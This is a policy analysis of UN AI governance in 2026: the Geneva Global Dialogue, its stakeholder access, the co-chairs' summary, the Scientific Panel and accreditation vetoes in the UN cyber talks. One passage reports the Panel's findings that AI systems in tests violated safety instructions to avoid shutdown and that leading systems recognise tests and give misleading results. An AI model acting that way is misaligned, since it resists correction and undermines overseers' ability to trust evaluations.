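The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside a larger AI summit run by the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU). NGOs, universities and companies had to upload a nomination letter for each representative to the UN registration page, on official letterhead and signed by the head of the organisation or department. The organisers reviewed every request. Consultative status was not required, so the NGO Committee's backlog did not affect registration.

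Registration required a "formal organizational affiliation", which excluded independent researchers and people from informal community groups that had no letterhead or leader to sign a letter. The UN had practical reasons to want an organisation to vouch for each visitor, and individuals could still send written submissions. But people affected by AI systems are less likely than people who build or study them to have an employer who will nominate them.

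Money was another barrier. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Dialogue lists four donors that helped selected participants from developing countries to attend: the ASEAN Foundation, Slovakia's foreign ministry and two German political foundations, the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung and the Heinrich Böll Foundation. The UN published their names because the resolution requires such contributions to be public.

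The attendance figures vary. The co-chairs' summary, as reported in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, gives more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. It also counts more than 1,000 stakeholder organisations, including companies, universities and international organisations as well as NGOs. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), on the *European Journal of International Law*'s blog EJIL: Talk!, gives more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, citing the UN's FAQ. The FAQ has since changed to "over 3,000". The higher number may have been a count of registrations, but the UN does not explain the difference.

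### Who got to speak

When the UN launched the Dialogue in New York in September 2025, the organisers mixed speakers from outside government with those from states. The United Nations' *High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2025) sets out the speaking rules, which gave individual delegations three minutes each.

Governments and other stakeholders were less integrated in Geneva. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists a two-hour plenary segment for governments on the first morning, followed by a one-hour segment for all stakeholders. The United Nations' *Setting the Scene* describes the second segment as a moderated exchange among governments, industry, civil society, academia, technical bodies and international organisations. At three minutes each, 20 people could speak in an hour, but there were over 1,000 organisations.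 The second day ended with another moderated plenary, a 90-minute session called the "Dialogue of Dialogues".

Speaking time had also been scarce during the preparations. At the consultation on 18 March, Tim Davies represented a network that studies how to give the public a voice in AI governance. He thanked a researcher from the University of Sheffield for sharing a speaking slot (Davies, 2026, *Informal Stakeholder Consultation on the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*).

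Most of the detailed discussion took place in four thematic sessions, on AI's opportunities and wider effects, on the gap between countries with and without AI capacity, on safety, and on human rights. A government representative and a stakeholder representative co-chaired each session. The United Nations invited applications for the co-chair posts until 28 May, less than six weeks before the meeting, and sought senior representatives. This arrangement was an advance on the Summit of the Future, where NGOs could join the dialogues but ambassadors ran the process. Participants could also sign up to speak from the floor, and there were 59 side events.

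In January 2026, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, published by the Center on International Cooperation, a policy institute at New York University, had warned against filling the two days with scripted national statements. The organisers avoided that, but governments and outsiders still spent much of the plenary time speaking one after another.

### What 1,532 submissions asked for

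The UN received 1,532 written submissions by the deadline of 30 April 2026 and posted them online, as it had done with the papers for the Pact. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026), a critique from the research organisation Digital Futures Lab, reports that more than half came from Asia and Africa and that civil society sent more than any other group.

The main finding was that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first (ITU's opening-day press release, *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*, 2026). Capacity-building here means helping countries get the computing power, data and skills to use and develop AI.

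The governments' choice is easy to understand because most UN members are developing countries, and most countries cannot build or inspect the leading AI models. These governments might reasonably see capacity as a condition for safety, since they need trained staff before they can regulate anything. The other groups' choice is harder to interpret because the resolution's theme of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI could cover both a biased hiring tool and a system that escapes human control. The ranking therefore does not show that NGOs and companies were mainly worried about catastrophic risks. The people who sent in submissions were also not a representative sample of any group.

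The programme listed the four themes in an order closer to the governments' ranking, with opportunities and capacity ahead of safety and human rights. Aneja and Gupta object to this, arguing that the UN treats more access to AI as good in itself and so leaves out who profits when a risky technology spreads.

More than 500 submissions, about a third of the total, called for the process to continue after July. The UN presents this as an area of consensus in a longer version of the press release, EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*. The other submissions may simply not have raised the point.

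### The coalitions' requests and the co-chairs' summary

On 31 July five civil society coalitions published a joint account of the meeting, the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). The coalitions were MAP-AI, the Global South Alliance, the Global Digital Justice Forum, the Global Digital Rights Coalition and the NGOs that belong to the Gender in Digital Coalition. The report was also a lobbying document, since it listed what they wanted the co-chairs to include in their summary.

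The co-chairs, UN ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, released an 18-page summary on 8 September, more than five weeks after the read-out. The summary lists four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces. The table compares the coalitions' requests with those four areas.

| Subject | The coalitions' request | Closest wording in the four points |
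|---|---|---|
| Red lines | Prohibitions or moratoria on AI uses that pose unacceptable risks to human rights, with a list of examples | None on prohibitions; opportunities should be "weighed against" risks |
| Precautionary approach | The baseline for all AI development and deployment | None; the same phrase about weighing |
| Human rights | A statement that international human rights law already applies to AI, and checks before harm occurs | Human rights "must be considered throughout the AI life cycle", in particular the protection of children |
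| Environmental costs | Mandatory impact assessments, comparable measurements and public disclosure | None |

If an item is missing from the four points, the co-chairs did not present it as an area of convergence, but participants may still have raised it in Geneva.

The coalitions' examples of red lines included biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, and systems that meaningfully add to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. They also listed AI that enables lethal force and AI that selects targets without meaningful human control. Those two were bound to be difficult because the resolution excludes military AI, although police also use lethal force.

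In April, the Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) had called for the Dialogue to produce agreed definitions of red lines, which would have required governments to negotiate. The July request was more realistic. The coalitions asked the co-chairs only to name cases with "clear or emerging consensus" for a ban or moratorium, which the co-chairs could have done on their own authority.

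A precautionary approach means acting against a serious danger before the proof is complete. It requires developers to show that a system is safe enough, whereas weighing opportunities against risks gives no one that burden and favours benefits that people can already measure over uncertain harms. Of the four requests, the one for precaution would have made the most difference if governments had followed it.

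The coalitions got part of what they wanted on human rights. As they had asked, the co-chairs' wording covers AI systems from design to use. But it only speaks of "considering" human rights, which a government can do and still decide against them, whereas it would have to comply with applicable law. The co-chairs had little agreement to report. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statements of the Group of 77 and China, Türkiye or Japan, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay all referred to AI grounded in human rights law.

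**Environmental costs.** The coalitions described AI's use of energy and minerals as a structural problem that falls mostly on developing countries. The co-chairs' first point refers to AI's "social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications", the same six adjectives in the same order as in paragraph 4(c) of the 2025 resolution. Neither list includes "environmental". However, Guterres pressed at the Dialogue for a UN initiative on AI's environmental transparency. The coalitions want environmental costs to be a priority at the second Dialogue.

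The emphasis on children is the most specific item in the four points. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) also notes that it stood out in the summary. The coalitions had asked for particular attention to children, but it is hard to credit them with the emphasis, because Guterres announced a child safety pledge at the same meeting and few governments would oppose the aim.

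### What the summary commits states to

UN staff describe the summary's four points as the co-chairs' own observations, "not a negotiated outcome document". No government approved the wording, so none has to act on it or record a reservation. By contrast, states had accepted even the weakest phrase in the Declaration on Future Generations, "take note".

Under the resolution, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will take the summary and contributions from stakeholders into account when they consult governments on common understandings. A point in the summary has a better chance of coming up again than one that appears only in a submission.

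A text that needs nobody's approval could in principle be bolder than a consensus text, because no state can block it. López and Tammsaar used some of this freedom. They recorded calls for more investment in computing power and skills, and they wrote that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026), the source of that quotation, adds that the co-chairs had to work carefully to keep every member state's support, even in how they grouped the themes. They probably judged that a list of proposed bans would reduce that support.

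The UN also set up an online Partnerships Hub for participants' own pledges and counted more than 350 "commitments, announcements and initiatives" on it. These are voluntary, and the total mixes promises with announcements, so it is a poor measure of what participants will do.

### Complaints about the process

The coalitions praised López and Tammsaar for bringing different groups into the Dialogue. They complained mainly that governments and other participants had few chances to talk directly to each other. They also found too few women and Indigenous people among the speakers and participants.

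Several of their nine procedural requests point to problems with the organisation. They asked the UN to tell speakers clearly when they are on the list, announce changes to panels at least two weeks ahead, and explain the roles of the co-chairs and facilitators. They wanted help with visas, especially for people from the Global South, and a way to contribute for those who could not attend or were not given the floor. They also asked that civil society get a proper share of the plenary slots reserved for developing countries, which governments and companies can otherwise fill.

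The Global Network Initiative co-organised a meeting on the sidelines in Geneva, where participants in discussion groups raised a more basic complaint. They agreed that international AI forums had created places to exchange views but did not show how outsiders' input affects the results, and they called for a move beyond "symbolic inclusion".

The UN's FAQ defines inclusion as a genuine opportunity to contribute "and to see those contributions reflected in outcomes". Anyone can read the submissions and the governments' statements online, whereas NGOs could not read states' amendments to the Pact. To meet its own definition, the UN would also have to explain why the co-chairs took up some requests and left out others, for instance in a short reply to each of the main proposals.

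### The case for a forum that only talks

UN staff defend the lack of negotiation as deliberate. They argue that it lets every country take part on an equal footing, without the constraints of formal bargaining, and builds a shared understanding that governments can later use in decisions. A small delegation with no AI specialists can learn and speak in such a meeting, but might just follow its regional group in a negotiation.

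Research ICT Africa, a think tank, compares the Dialogue to the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting that has no power to decide but influences what governments discuss. It argues that several organisations already run overlapping AI initiatives, and that powerful actors can choose whichever suits them best. In its view, a universal meeting could help African governments put forward the African Union's AI strategy together, instead of dealing one by one with larger powers. It warns that norms from the Dialogue will have little effect unless African states set up independent oversight at home.

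Aneja and Gupta are skeptical. They point out that researchers and affected communities have already documented many of the harms under discussion, so the main difficulty is getting anyone to act. In their view, the Dialogue paid little attention to who causes these harms, whether AI companies or governments, and the UN has no authority to turn talk into enforceable commitments. They propose separating the well-documented harms from the questions that still need deliberation, and using the documented harms to set expectations such as mandatory disclosure and enforceable red lines.

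That distinction is a good one, and it narrows the case for discussion. Governments do not yet agree on what to do about AI agents that act with little supervision, and two days of discussion may help. But they do not need more discussion to establish that AI-generated sexual images of children are harmful.

The absence of the United States weakens the case further. The Scientific Panel uses an estimate that the country has 75% of the computing power among the world's top 500 AI supercomputers. Aneja and Gupta say it stayed outside the Dialogue or on its edges. The Dialogue can't bind anyone, so it has to rely on attendance and persuasion, and in Geneva it could do little to persuade the most important government.

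The Dialogue's openness is also connected to its lack of power. States let in over 1,000 organisations when there was no text to negotiate. This is weak evidence that they would do the same for a negotiation.

### Choosing the Panel's 40 members

The Scientific Panel has no seats for NGOs or companies, but people who work for them can apply as individuals. The few who are selected write a report that the UN presents to every government.

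More than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel's 40 places. ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed them, according to Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*. Guterres had to consider expertise, gender and region, and give "due consideration" to government nominees. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer. IISD's *UN Secretary-General proposes experts to serve on scientific panel on AI* dates his list of proposed members to 4 February 2026.

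The General Assembly appointed all 40 Panel members on 12 February by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the UN record of the meeting. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states are not in the count. The United States had asked for the vote, and its delegate argued that the Panel went beyond the UN's mandate, although the Assembly had created it by consensus less than six months earlier. Ukraine was concerned about the Russian candidate's ties to state institutions. Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that there was a vote at all.

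Neither objection kept anyone off the Panel, which includes two members from the United States. The Assembly voted on all 40 names together and decided by majority, so a state that objected to one name could only abstain or vote against the whole list.

Members serve "in their personal capacity", which means that they do not represent their government or employer or take instructions from them. The resolution bars UN employees but not people who work for governments or AI companies. It requires candidates to disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, and to keep doing so if appointed. Ukraine's concern was about the weakness of this arrangement, which is that disclosure reveals a member's dependence on an employer but does not remove it.

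The members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, as co-chairs. The Panel has full control over the content of its reports, whereas governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate science panel line by line. This control protects the Panel's independence but makes its findings easier to ignore, since no government has approved them.

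### Severe risks in the preliminary report

The Panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its appointment and in time for the Geneva dialogue. It describes the text as a "broad consensus" and does not expect each member to endorse every point (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The executive summary covers benefits at length, including earlier detection of breast cancer and faster drug research, before discussing the dangers.

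Its warning about severe risks is direct. The gap between AI's fast-improving abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The Panel describes several ways this could happen:

- Novices could use AI for malicious purposes that once took expertise, in areas such as cyberattacks, biotechnology and financial manipulation.
- People could lose control of highly autonomous systems, because reliable methods for keeping control do not exist. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.
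- Tests could give false reassurance. Leading systems are getting better at recognising when they are being tested and can produce misleading results.
- Several AI agents could interact in ways that create new risks.

The Panel also warns that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries could allow "authoritarian capture" and weaken democratic accountability. Some researchers on existential risk worry that this could become permanent, but the executive summary does not include that warning. It also does not use the word "existential" or set a threshold for "catastrophic". The Panel reasons from what AI systems do now and, unlike Toby Ord, does not estimate the chance of a disaster this century.

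This still goes clearly beyond what states and the UN had written before. In the Compact, states acknowledged risks "not yet fully known". The UN's survey for the Global Risk Report described AI risk to respondents without mentioning a loss of human control. Reuters' *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026) led with the warning. But two months later, the co-chairs' four points mentioned neither catastrophic harm nor loss of control.

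The Panel also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they make major decisions but may get it too late to act. This is close to the coalitions' argument for precaution. Because the resolution forbids the Panel to prescribe policy, it can report that nobody knows how to control highly autonomous systems reliably but cannot recommend that companies stop building them.

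Outside groups can draw the conclusions instead, and the coalitions have already begun to do so. They supported their request for a working group on authentic content by citing the Panel's finding that AI can erode people's shared sense of reality. They also cited the Panel's doubts about existing liability rules to support a call for international cooperation on who pays for harm. A scientific finding carrying the UN's name is more useful to a lobbyist than another NGO report, even though the Panel's text does not represent the UN's views.

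### Preparing for New York, May 2027

The second Dialogue will be held in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside the UN's annual forum on science and technology for development. On 16 October 2026 the Assembly's president appointed Ambassadors Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea as co-chairs, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The Panel has started issuing thematic briefs, and its first comprehensive report, due in 2027, will inform the discussions.

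Williams and Cha have a harder job than López and Tammsaar had, because they must try to get governments to agree on common understandings. The resolution describes their consultations as "intergovernmental". Contributions from stakeholders are to be taken into account, but NGOs have no stated right to attend the talks, see drafts or comment on them. The rules for the Summit of the Future did not state such a right either, and states closed the negotiations on the Pact.

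The coalitions asked the new co-chairs to keep holding online and regional consultations and to attend the Internet Governance Forum, which falls between the two Dialogues. Aneja and Gupta want regional meetings that continue from year to year, and formal ways for evidence from civil society and affected communities to influence priorities. Visas will matter more than they did in Geneva because foreign participants will need permission to enter the United States.

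The results will go into the high-level review of the Compact in September 2027. At that review the General Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue, and on what terms. The Panel's current members are appointed until February 2029.

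## Cyber security talks and the power of one state to exclude

In the UN's cyber security talks, unlike in the AI Dialogue, a single government can exclude an organisation and doesn't have to give a reason. In 2026 states blocked 50 organisations this way, and Russia alone objected to 43 of them. Egriselda López of El Salvador, who co-chaired the AI Dialogue in Geneva, also chairs these talks and had to deal with the exclusions.

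The talks concern how states should behave towards one another in cyberspace, for example when a government's hackers could shut down another country's power grid. A separate UN convention covers ordinary cybercrime. According to *UN Cyber Processes*, a guide by the British digital rights organisation Global Partners Digital, small groups of government experts handled the subject at first. A working group open to all states followed in 2018, and a second one ran from 2021 to 2025. In its final report, the second group agreed by consensus to make the talks permanent. The General Assembly endorsed the new body, the Global Mechanism, without a vote on 1 December 2025.

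The Mechanism takes over eleven voluntary norms of state behaviour and a directory of officials whom governments can contact in a crisis. Russia wants a binding treaty as well, while many other states would rather carry out what they have already agreed. States can discuss how well they are following the norms at an annual plenary and a review conference every five years. *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026), an analysis from the European cyber diplomacy project EU Cyber Direct, expresses the hope that these fixed dates will put some pressure on governments.

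### The first round of vetoes, in 2022

States took until April 2022, after months of talks, to agree on how outsiders could join the second working group. The accreditation results came out that summer. According to CADE's *Results of the accreditation of stakeholders to the OEWG 2021-2025 raises concerns*, 54 of 86 applicants were admitted, in addition to 17 organisations with consultative status.

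Of the 32 organisations refused, Ukraine blocked a few Russian ones and Russia blocked the rest, according to *Consensus, multilateralism, and cyber peace* (Pytlak, 2022). They included Microsoft, the World Economic Forum, the London think tank Chatham House and the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an association of specialists who respond to cyberattacks. The Russian ones included the security company Kaspersky and the Moscow State Institute of International Relations (MGIMO), a university run by the foreign ministry. Twenty-eight organisations and companies asked the group's chair to have the decision reversed.

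The working group also held informal meetings between its sessions, with looser rules. In December 2022, Russia's delegate thanked the chair for letting several Russian non-state bodies take part in one. The British delegate told the 2026 plenary that organisations without accreditation had attended and spoken at another, in May 2024. Both precedents matter for the current dispute between states.

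### An application in 2026, step by step

States kept the objection rule for the Global Mechanism and added more consultation after an objection. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, publishes the rules and acts as the secretariat. The dates below come mainly from López's report to the July plenary, as recorded in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026).

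| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 to 30 April | The organisation applies, describing its purpose, programmes and relevant activities |
| Until noon on 20 May | States examine the applications; any application without a written objection succeeds |
| 1 June | The Chair sends all states the objections and any reasons she has received |
| From June, for up to three months | The Chair consults the objecting states |
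| 20 July | The Chair reports to the plenary, and states exchange views |
| Any time after consultations | The Chair may propose admitting a blocked organisation, if there is consensus |

States agreed to use objections "judiciously, bearing in mind the spirit of inclusivity", but did not say what this meant. An objecting state gives the general basis of its objection only "on a voluntary basis". The organisation it objects to has no right to see the reasons or reply to them, and takes part in the consultations only if the objecting state agrees to talk to it. Under the UN's 1996 rules for large conferences, by contrast, an applicant may respond to a state's comments.

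The last step gives the objecting state a second veto. The Mechanism can admit a blocked organisation only by consensus, so the state that objected must change its mind or at least stay silent. The Mechanism never votes, unlike the General Assembly, which decided on the list for the Summit of the Future. Hakmeh and Kaspar (2026) point out in *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* that a blocked organisation cannot appeal to anyone else.

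Accreditation lasts for the rest of the five-year cycle. A rejected organisation can reapply in the next annual window, when any state can object again. Hakmeh and Kaspar worry that states will block the same organisations by default each time.

Accredited organisations may attend the plenaries and review conferences and speak in a session reserved for stakeholders. They may also speak after states in other sessions if time allows and the Chair agrees. They still had to register between 1 June and 13 July for the July plenary, according to UNODA's *NGO Registration* (2026).

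### Seventy applicants or ninety-two?

Most accounts of the 2026 round, including those of Hakmeh and Kaspar and the Dutch delegate at the plenary, give 92 applicants and 50 refusals. But the National Association for International Information Security, a Russian body that applied successfully, cites the secretariat for a total of 70 applicants (NAIIS (2026)). The EU also used 70. In the *EU Statement* (2026) published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS, 43 of "the 70 entities that applied within the procedure" faced objections. When the EU's speaker delivered the statement, the 43 became 50 but the 70 stayed the same.

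Russia blocked 43 of the 50 non-governmental groups that faced objections. Only other states objected to the remaining seven.

The difference between 70 and 92 probably comes from consultative status. In 2022 CADE counted organisations with that status separately from the 86 other applicants. If the secretariat did the same in 2026, 70 organisations applied without consultative status and 22 with it. The EU's phrase "within the procedure" fits this explanation, but the Russian association's "in total" does not. López gave the plenary no total, but she said the secretariat had circulated requests from both kinds of organisation, so consultative status may not have protected any organisation from an objection this time.

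Other delegates seem to have used different totals without noticing. Britain's delegate said that Russia had objected to more than half of all applicants, which is true only if the total was 70. Switzerland's delegate said "almost half", which is true only if it was 92. A speaker for a UN youth group said that more than 60 organisations faced objections, perhaps counting an organisation twice when two states objected to it.

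| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants without consultative status | 86 | Probably 70 |
| Organisations with consultative status | 17 | Probably 22 |
| Total | 103 | 92 |
| Refused | 32 | 50 |
| Admitted | 71 | 42 |
| Share of the total refused | 31% | 54% |

If consultative status did protect organisations in 2026, the refusal rate among applicants without it rose from 37% to 71%. The rate rose by well over half on either basis.

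### Who lost their place

At the plenary, governments named some of the organisations that Russia had blocked. Poland's delegate spoke up for a centre at the University of Łódź that studies international law in cyberspace, and Estonia's delegate spoke up for Cyber Law International and the Cyber Policy Group. Russia had also blocked four Italian organisations. The EU complained that its own Institute for Security Studies, which had run training and side events for delegates, had been excluded. The British delegate said that six of the blocked organisations had been accredited to the previous working group.

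Two of the critics, Joyce Hakmeh, who works with Oxford Information Labs, and Lea Kaspar, who directs Global Partners Digital, disclose in their article that states blocked both organisations. Global Partners Digital also helped to coordinate the main protest letter. Hakmeh and Kaspar therefore have an obvious interest in the outcome, but governments on several continents have confirmed their main figures.

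Exclusion isn't always permanent. FIRST, Chatham House and MGIMO all failed in 2022, and all three spoke as accredited organisations in July 2026.

### Russia's reasons

Russia has explained its policy in general terms but not case by case. In a statement to the working group in December 2022 (Russian Federation, 2022), its delegate said that Russia looks for applicants with professionalism, technical expertise, readiness for "depoliticized dialogue" and respect for the group's mandate. The delegate accused some supposedly independent experts of distorting facts to fulfil political orders, and gave the example of a Harvard research centre's index of national cyber capabilities. Russia considered the index a speculative attempt to portray it as organising computer attacks and associating with cybercriminals.

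In July 2026 Russia's delegate said that every organisation Russia had blocked had either made unfounded political attributions of cyberattacks to particular states or spread propaganda against countries. The delegate added that member states had agreed to the objection rule and had every right to use it.

The rules give Russia some support, because they require stakeholders to keep their contributions technical, objective and "apolitical". But this requirement applies to what stakeholders say in the Mechanism's meetings, and the Chair is supposed to enforce it, whereas Russia judges applicants by everything they have published elsewhere. It is also hard to believe that Russia's reason applies to all 43 organisations. Poland's delegate denied that the Łódź centre makes political attributions, and Pytlak found that a few of the organisations blocked in 2022 offered purely technical expertise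 and did no policy work.

A practical argument for Russia's position is that a government may be less willing to compromise in a forum where outsiders accuse it of crimes. But excluding outsiders doesn't stop the accusations. In the same July debate, Estonia's delegate linked Russia's security service, the FSB, to the sabotage of critical infrastructure.

### Why others block Russian groups

Russia also complains that the rule has been used against it. In 2022 its delegate said that some countries were blocking organisations merely because of where they came from. In 2026 its delegate expressed disappointment that states had rejected Russian NGOs that met the criteria, asked for an explanation, and reminded other delegations to use objections with caution.

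Ukraine had given a reason in 2022, saying that the Russian organisations had a relationship with their government, which had invaded Ukraine five months earlier. MGIMO plainly has such a relationship, but it is less obvious that Kaspersky, a private company, does.

In 2026 Estonia, on behalf of the EU, objected to the Russian security company Positive Technologies and published its reasons. The company belongs to a group that holds a licence administered by the FSB. Estonia's delegate said the company had been supporting the FSB as a client and that the group had been under EU sanctions since June 2023. So in at least this case, there was a public answer to Russia's request for an explanation.

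Estonia's delegate distinguished between criticism of a state, which is normal at the UN, and close links to those who carry out attacks. The distinction is reasonable but would be hard to apply evenly, because many Western security companies also work for their governments' intelligence services, and a hostile state could cite the EU's reasoning against them. The EU's better argument is about procedure. It blocked one company and explained why, so that others could judge the decision.

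Some Russian organisations were able to take part. At the plenary, MGIMO's speaker called for binding international agreements on information security, as NAIIS had done at an online meeting three days earlier. The Russian government takes the same position, but that doesn't prove that either organisation was acting on instructions, since many of the Western groups also agree with their own governments about the Mechanism.

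### The July plenary

López contacted the eight objecting states and suggested alternatives, including direct talks with the organisations concerned. The states explained their concerns in more detail, but all maintained their objections. On 20 July, she told the plenary that she had not been able to arrange any additional accreditations.

About 20 delegations then criticised the scale of the objections or the lack of reasons for them. The United States delegate said that Washington had not objected to anyone and compared the result to an agricultural convention without farmers. Kiribati's delegate accepted that states had a right to object but said that "an objection was meant to open a conversation, not to quietly close a door". Japan and South Korea wanted objecting states to give their reasons. China, Cuba, Iran and Nicaragua defended the agreed procedure or Russia's right to use it.

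No state withdrew an objection during the debate. At the end, the Mechanism took note of the official list of accredited organisations without objection. López promised to keep trying.

The debate produced the public record that Hakmeh and Kaspar had asked for. They had expected no reversals before the session and wanted governments to press for reasons so that others could test them. Russia's delegate gave a reason only after other delegations complained, and Poland's and Estonia's delegates disputed it on the spot. Canada's delegate said that states had no scheduled exchange of this kind under the 2022 rules.

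The organisations had made their case three days earlier, in Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026). Its 37 signatories, including Microsoft, FIRST and several law professors, accepted that states may object, but asked for objective and consistent criteria, enough explanation to allow a dialogue, and good-faith talks with the organisations affected. They also wanted states to keep blocked groups informed about the discussions.

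Fourteen accredited organisations had asked to speak in the session reserved for stakeholders. López gave each of them four minutes, according to the United Nations transcript. Several used part of their time to protest on behalf of the organisations that had been excluded. The Kenya ICT Action Network and the Brazilian think tank InternetLab also presented views they had gathered from the wider community, so a blocked group could still have its point heard if an accredited one was willing to make it. Others spoke about their own specialities. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, which mediates in armed conflicts, proposed work on how enemies could build trust in cyberspace after a ceasefire, when neither side can count or lock away the other's malware.

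### The case for and against the veto

The main argument for the veto is that states accepted it by consensus, in talks that belong to governments. It may also have been a condition for letting outsiders in at all, since a state that can keep out organisations it considers hostile has less reason to oppose outside participation in general. Switzerland's delegate criticised the 2026 objections but credited Russia's initiative in creating the working groups with giving stakeholders access to the UN's cyber discussions. Estonia's objection shows that governments in favour of openness also find the veto useful.

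Critics of this power argue mainly that governments need the expertise of excluded organisations. Private companies and technical bodies run most of the internet, and they often detect an attack before any government does. Hakmeh and Kaspar add that rich governments can consult companies and researchers at home, while poorer ones rely on meeting experts at the UN. Delegates from several small or remote countries agreed. Kiribati's delegate said that excluded organisations were often the partners small island states depend on most, and New Zealand's delegate said that outside experts helped to level "the information playing field".

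This argument is sound, but most of the expertise would come in outside the plenary. Accreditation gives a group four minutes to speak in a separate session, and a blocked group can still watch the webcast, hold side events or join a national delegation. It mainly loses the chance to talk to delegates in the building while they are working on a text, which is when Hakmeh and Kaspar think outside input counts most.

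The weakest part of the procedure is that states do not have to give reasons for their objections. If a state says it objects because an organisation has ties to an intelligence service, the organisation can produce evidence or send someone else. Without a stated reason, the Chair has little information to work with. But requiring reasons might not change much on its own, because a state could give the same one 43 times, much as Russia did with its general explanation in July.

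Requiring several states to object together, or allowing a vote to overrule an objection, would do more. Mexico's delegate came close to this, arguing that consensus should mean seeking the greatest possible support, not giving one state the power to block. The principle is attractive, but in 2025 states made any reversal depend on consensus, so Russia would have to agree to a change in the rule. The first review conference, due in the fifth year of the cycle, is the obvious occasion to propose one.

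Visas are another obstacle, which a state can create without ever objecting to anyone. At the July 2022 session, Russia complained that its expert had not received a US visa, and China reported the same problem for some Chinese civil society groups.

### Do objections apply to the thematic groups?

The Mechanism has two "dedicated thematic groups", one on specific threats to cyber security and one on helping countries build their defences. They will meet for the first time in New York from 7 to 11 December 2026. They are informal, so they can discuss problems in detail and draft recommendations, but only the plenary can adopt anything.

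Canada, Britain, Colombia, Chile and others maintain that objections apply only to formal meetings and that blocked organisations can therefore take part in December. The wording supports them. The accreditation rules mention only "substantive plenary sessions and review conferences". The mandate of the first group provides for "the participation of, inter alia, technical experts and other stakeholders", and UNODA quotes that mandate on its page for the December meetings.

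Other states disagree. Iran's delegate argued that the rules states negotiated for the Mechanism cover all of it and that general UN practice cannot override them. Russia's delegate went further, arguing that only invited speakers may take part, that all states must approve the briefings, and that the speakers must come from accredited organisations. *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), by the Russian association NAIIS, calls López's plan to include NGOs in the groups "debatable".

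Iran's claim that the text makes no distinction between meetings is hard to reconcile with a clause that names two kinds of meeting and omits the third. Russia's position also seems inconsistent with the thanks it expressed in 2022, when an informal meeting gave Russian organisations a way into the talks. Russia's delegate could reply that the new groups are different because they prepare recommendations for the plenary.

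China's delegate argued that if the groups followed different rules from the plenary, states would have less confidence in their results, and the groups could turn into "a workshop or even a side event". According to the United Nations transcript of a later meeting, the delegate suggested that countries wanting unrestricted discussions with NGOs could hold them in a separate room and take home whatever they found useful.

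López is willing to act without unanimity when she thinks the rules allow it. In June she appointed diplomats from Australia, Egypt, Malaysia and the Netherlands to run the two groups. Eight states, including China, Iran and Russia, objected that this needed consensus and dissociated themselves from the procedure, but the appointments stood. For the December meetings, she has proposed that states nominate a pool of experts, from which the organisers would choose people to brief the groups. This could let a blocked organisation take part if a friendly government nominated one of its staff, though Iran wants to limit the pool to accredited organisations.

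If she admits organisations that Russia has blocked, the objecting states cannot easily stop her in an informal meeting. But each of them will again have a veto over the groups' recommendations at the 2027 plenary.

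## Autonomous weapons talks and the removal of observers

Russia has repeatedly tried to have NGOs already attending the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons sent out or limited to a slot at the end. It succeeded in November 2022, when the chair asked campaigners to leave while governments continued. In the cyber security talks, by contrast, a state can exclude an organisation before the first meeting.

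An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without anyone approving the strike. The person who activates it may not know exactly what, when or where it will hit (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A remotely operated drone is not an autonomous weapon if its operator chooses the target and decides to strike.

### The convention and its observers

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty against weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. The CCW is a framework whose five protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Binding rules on autonomous weapons would normally become a sixth protocol. The convention has 128 parties, so about a third of the world's states are outside it.

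The parties decide everything by consensus, including each meeting's agenda. They have not agreed a new law regulating weapons in 30 years, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). A Group of Governmental Experts, open to all parties, does the detailed work on autonomous weapons and also needs consensus for its reports.

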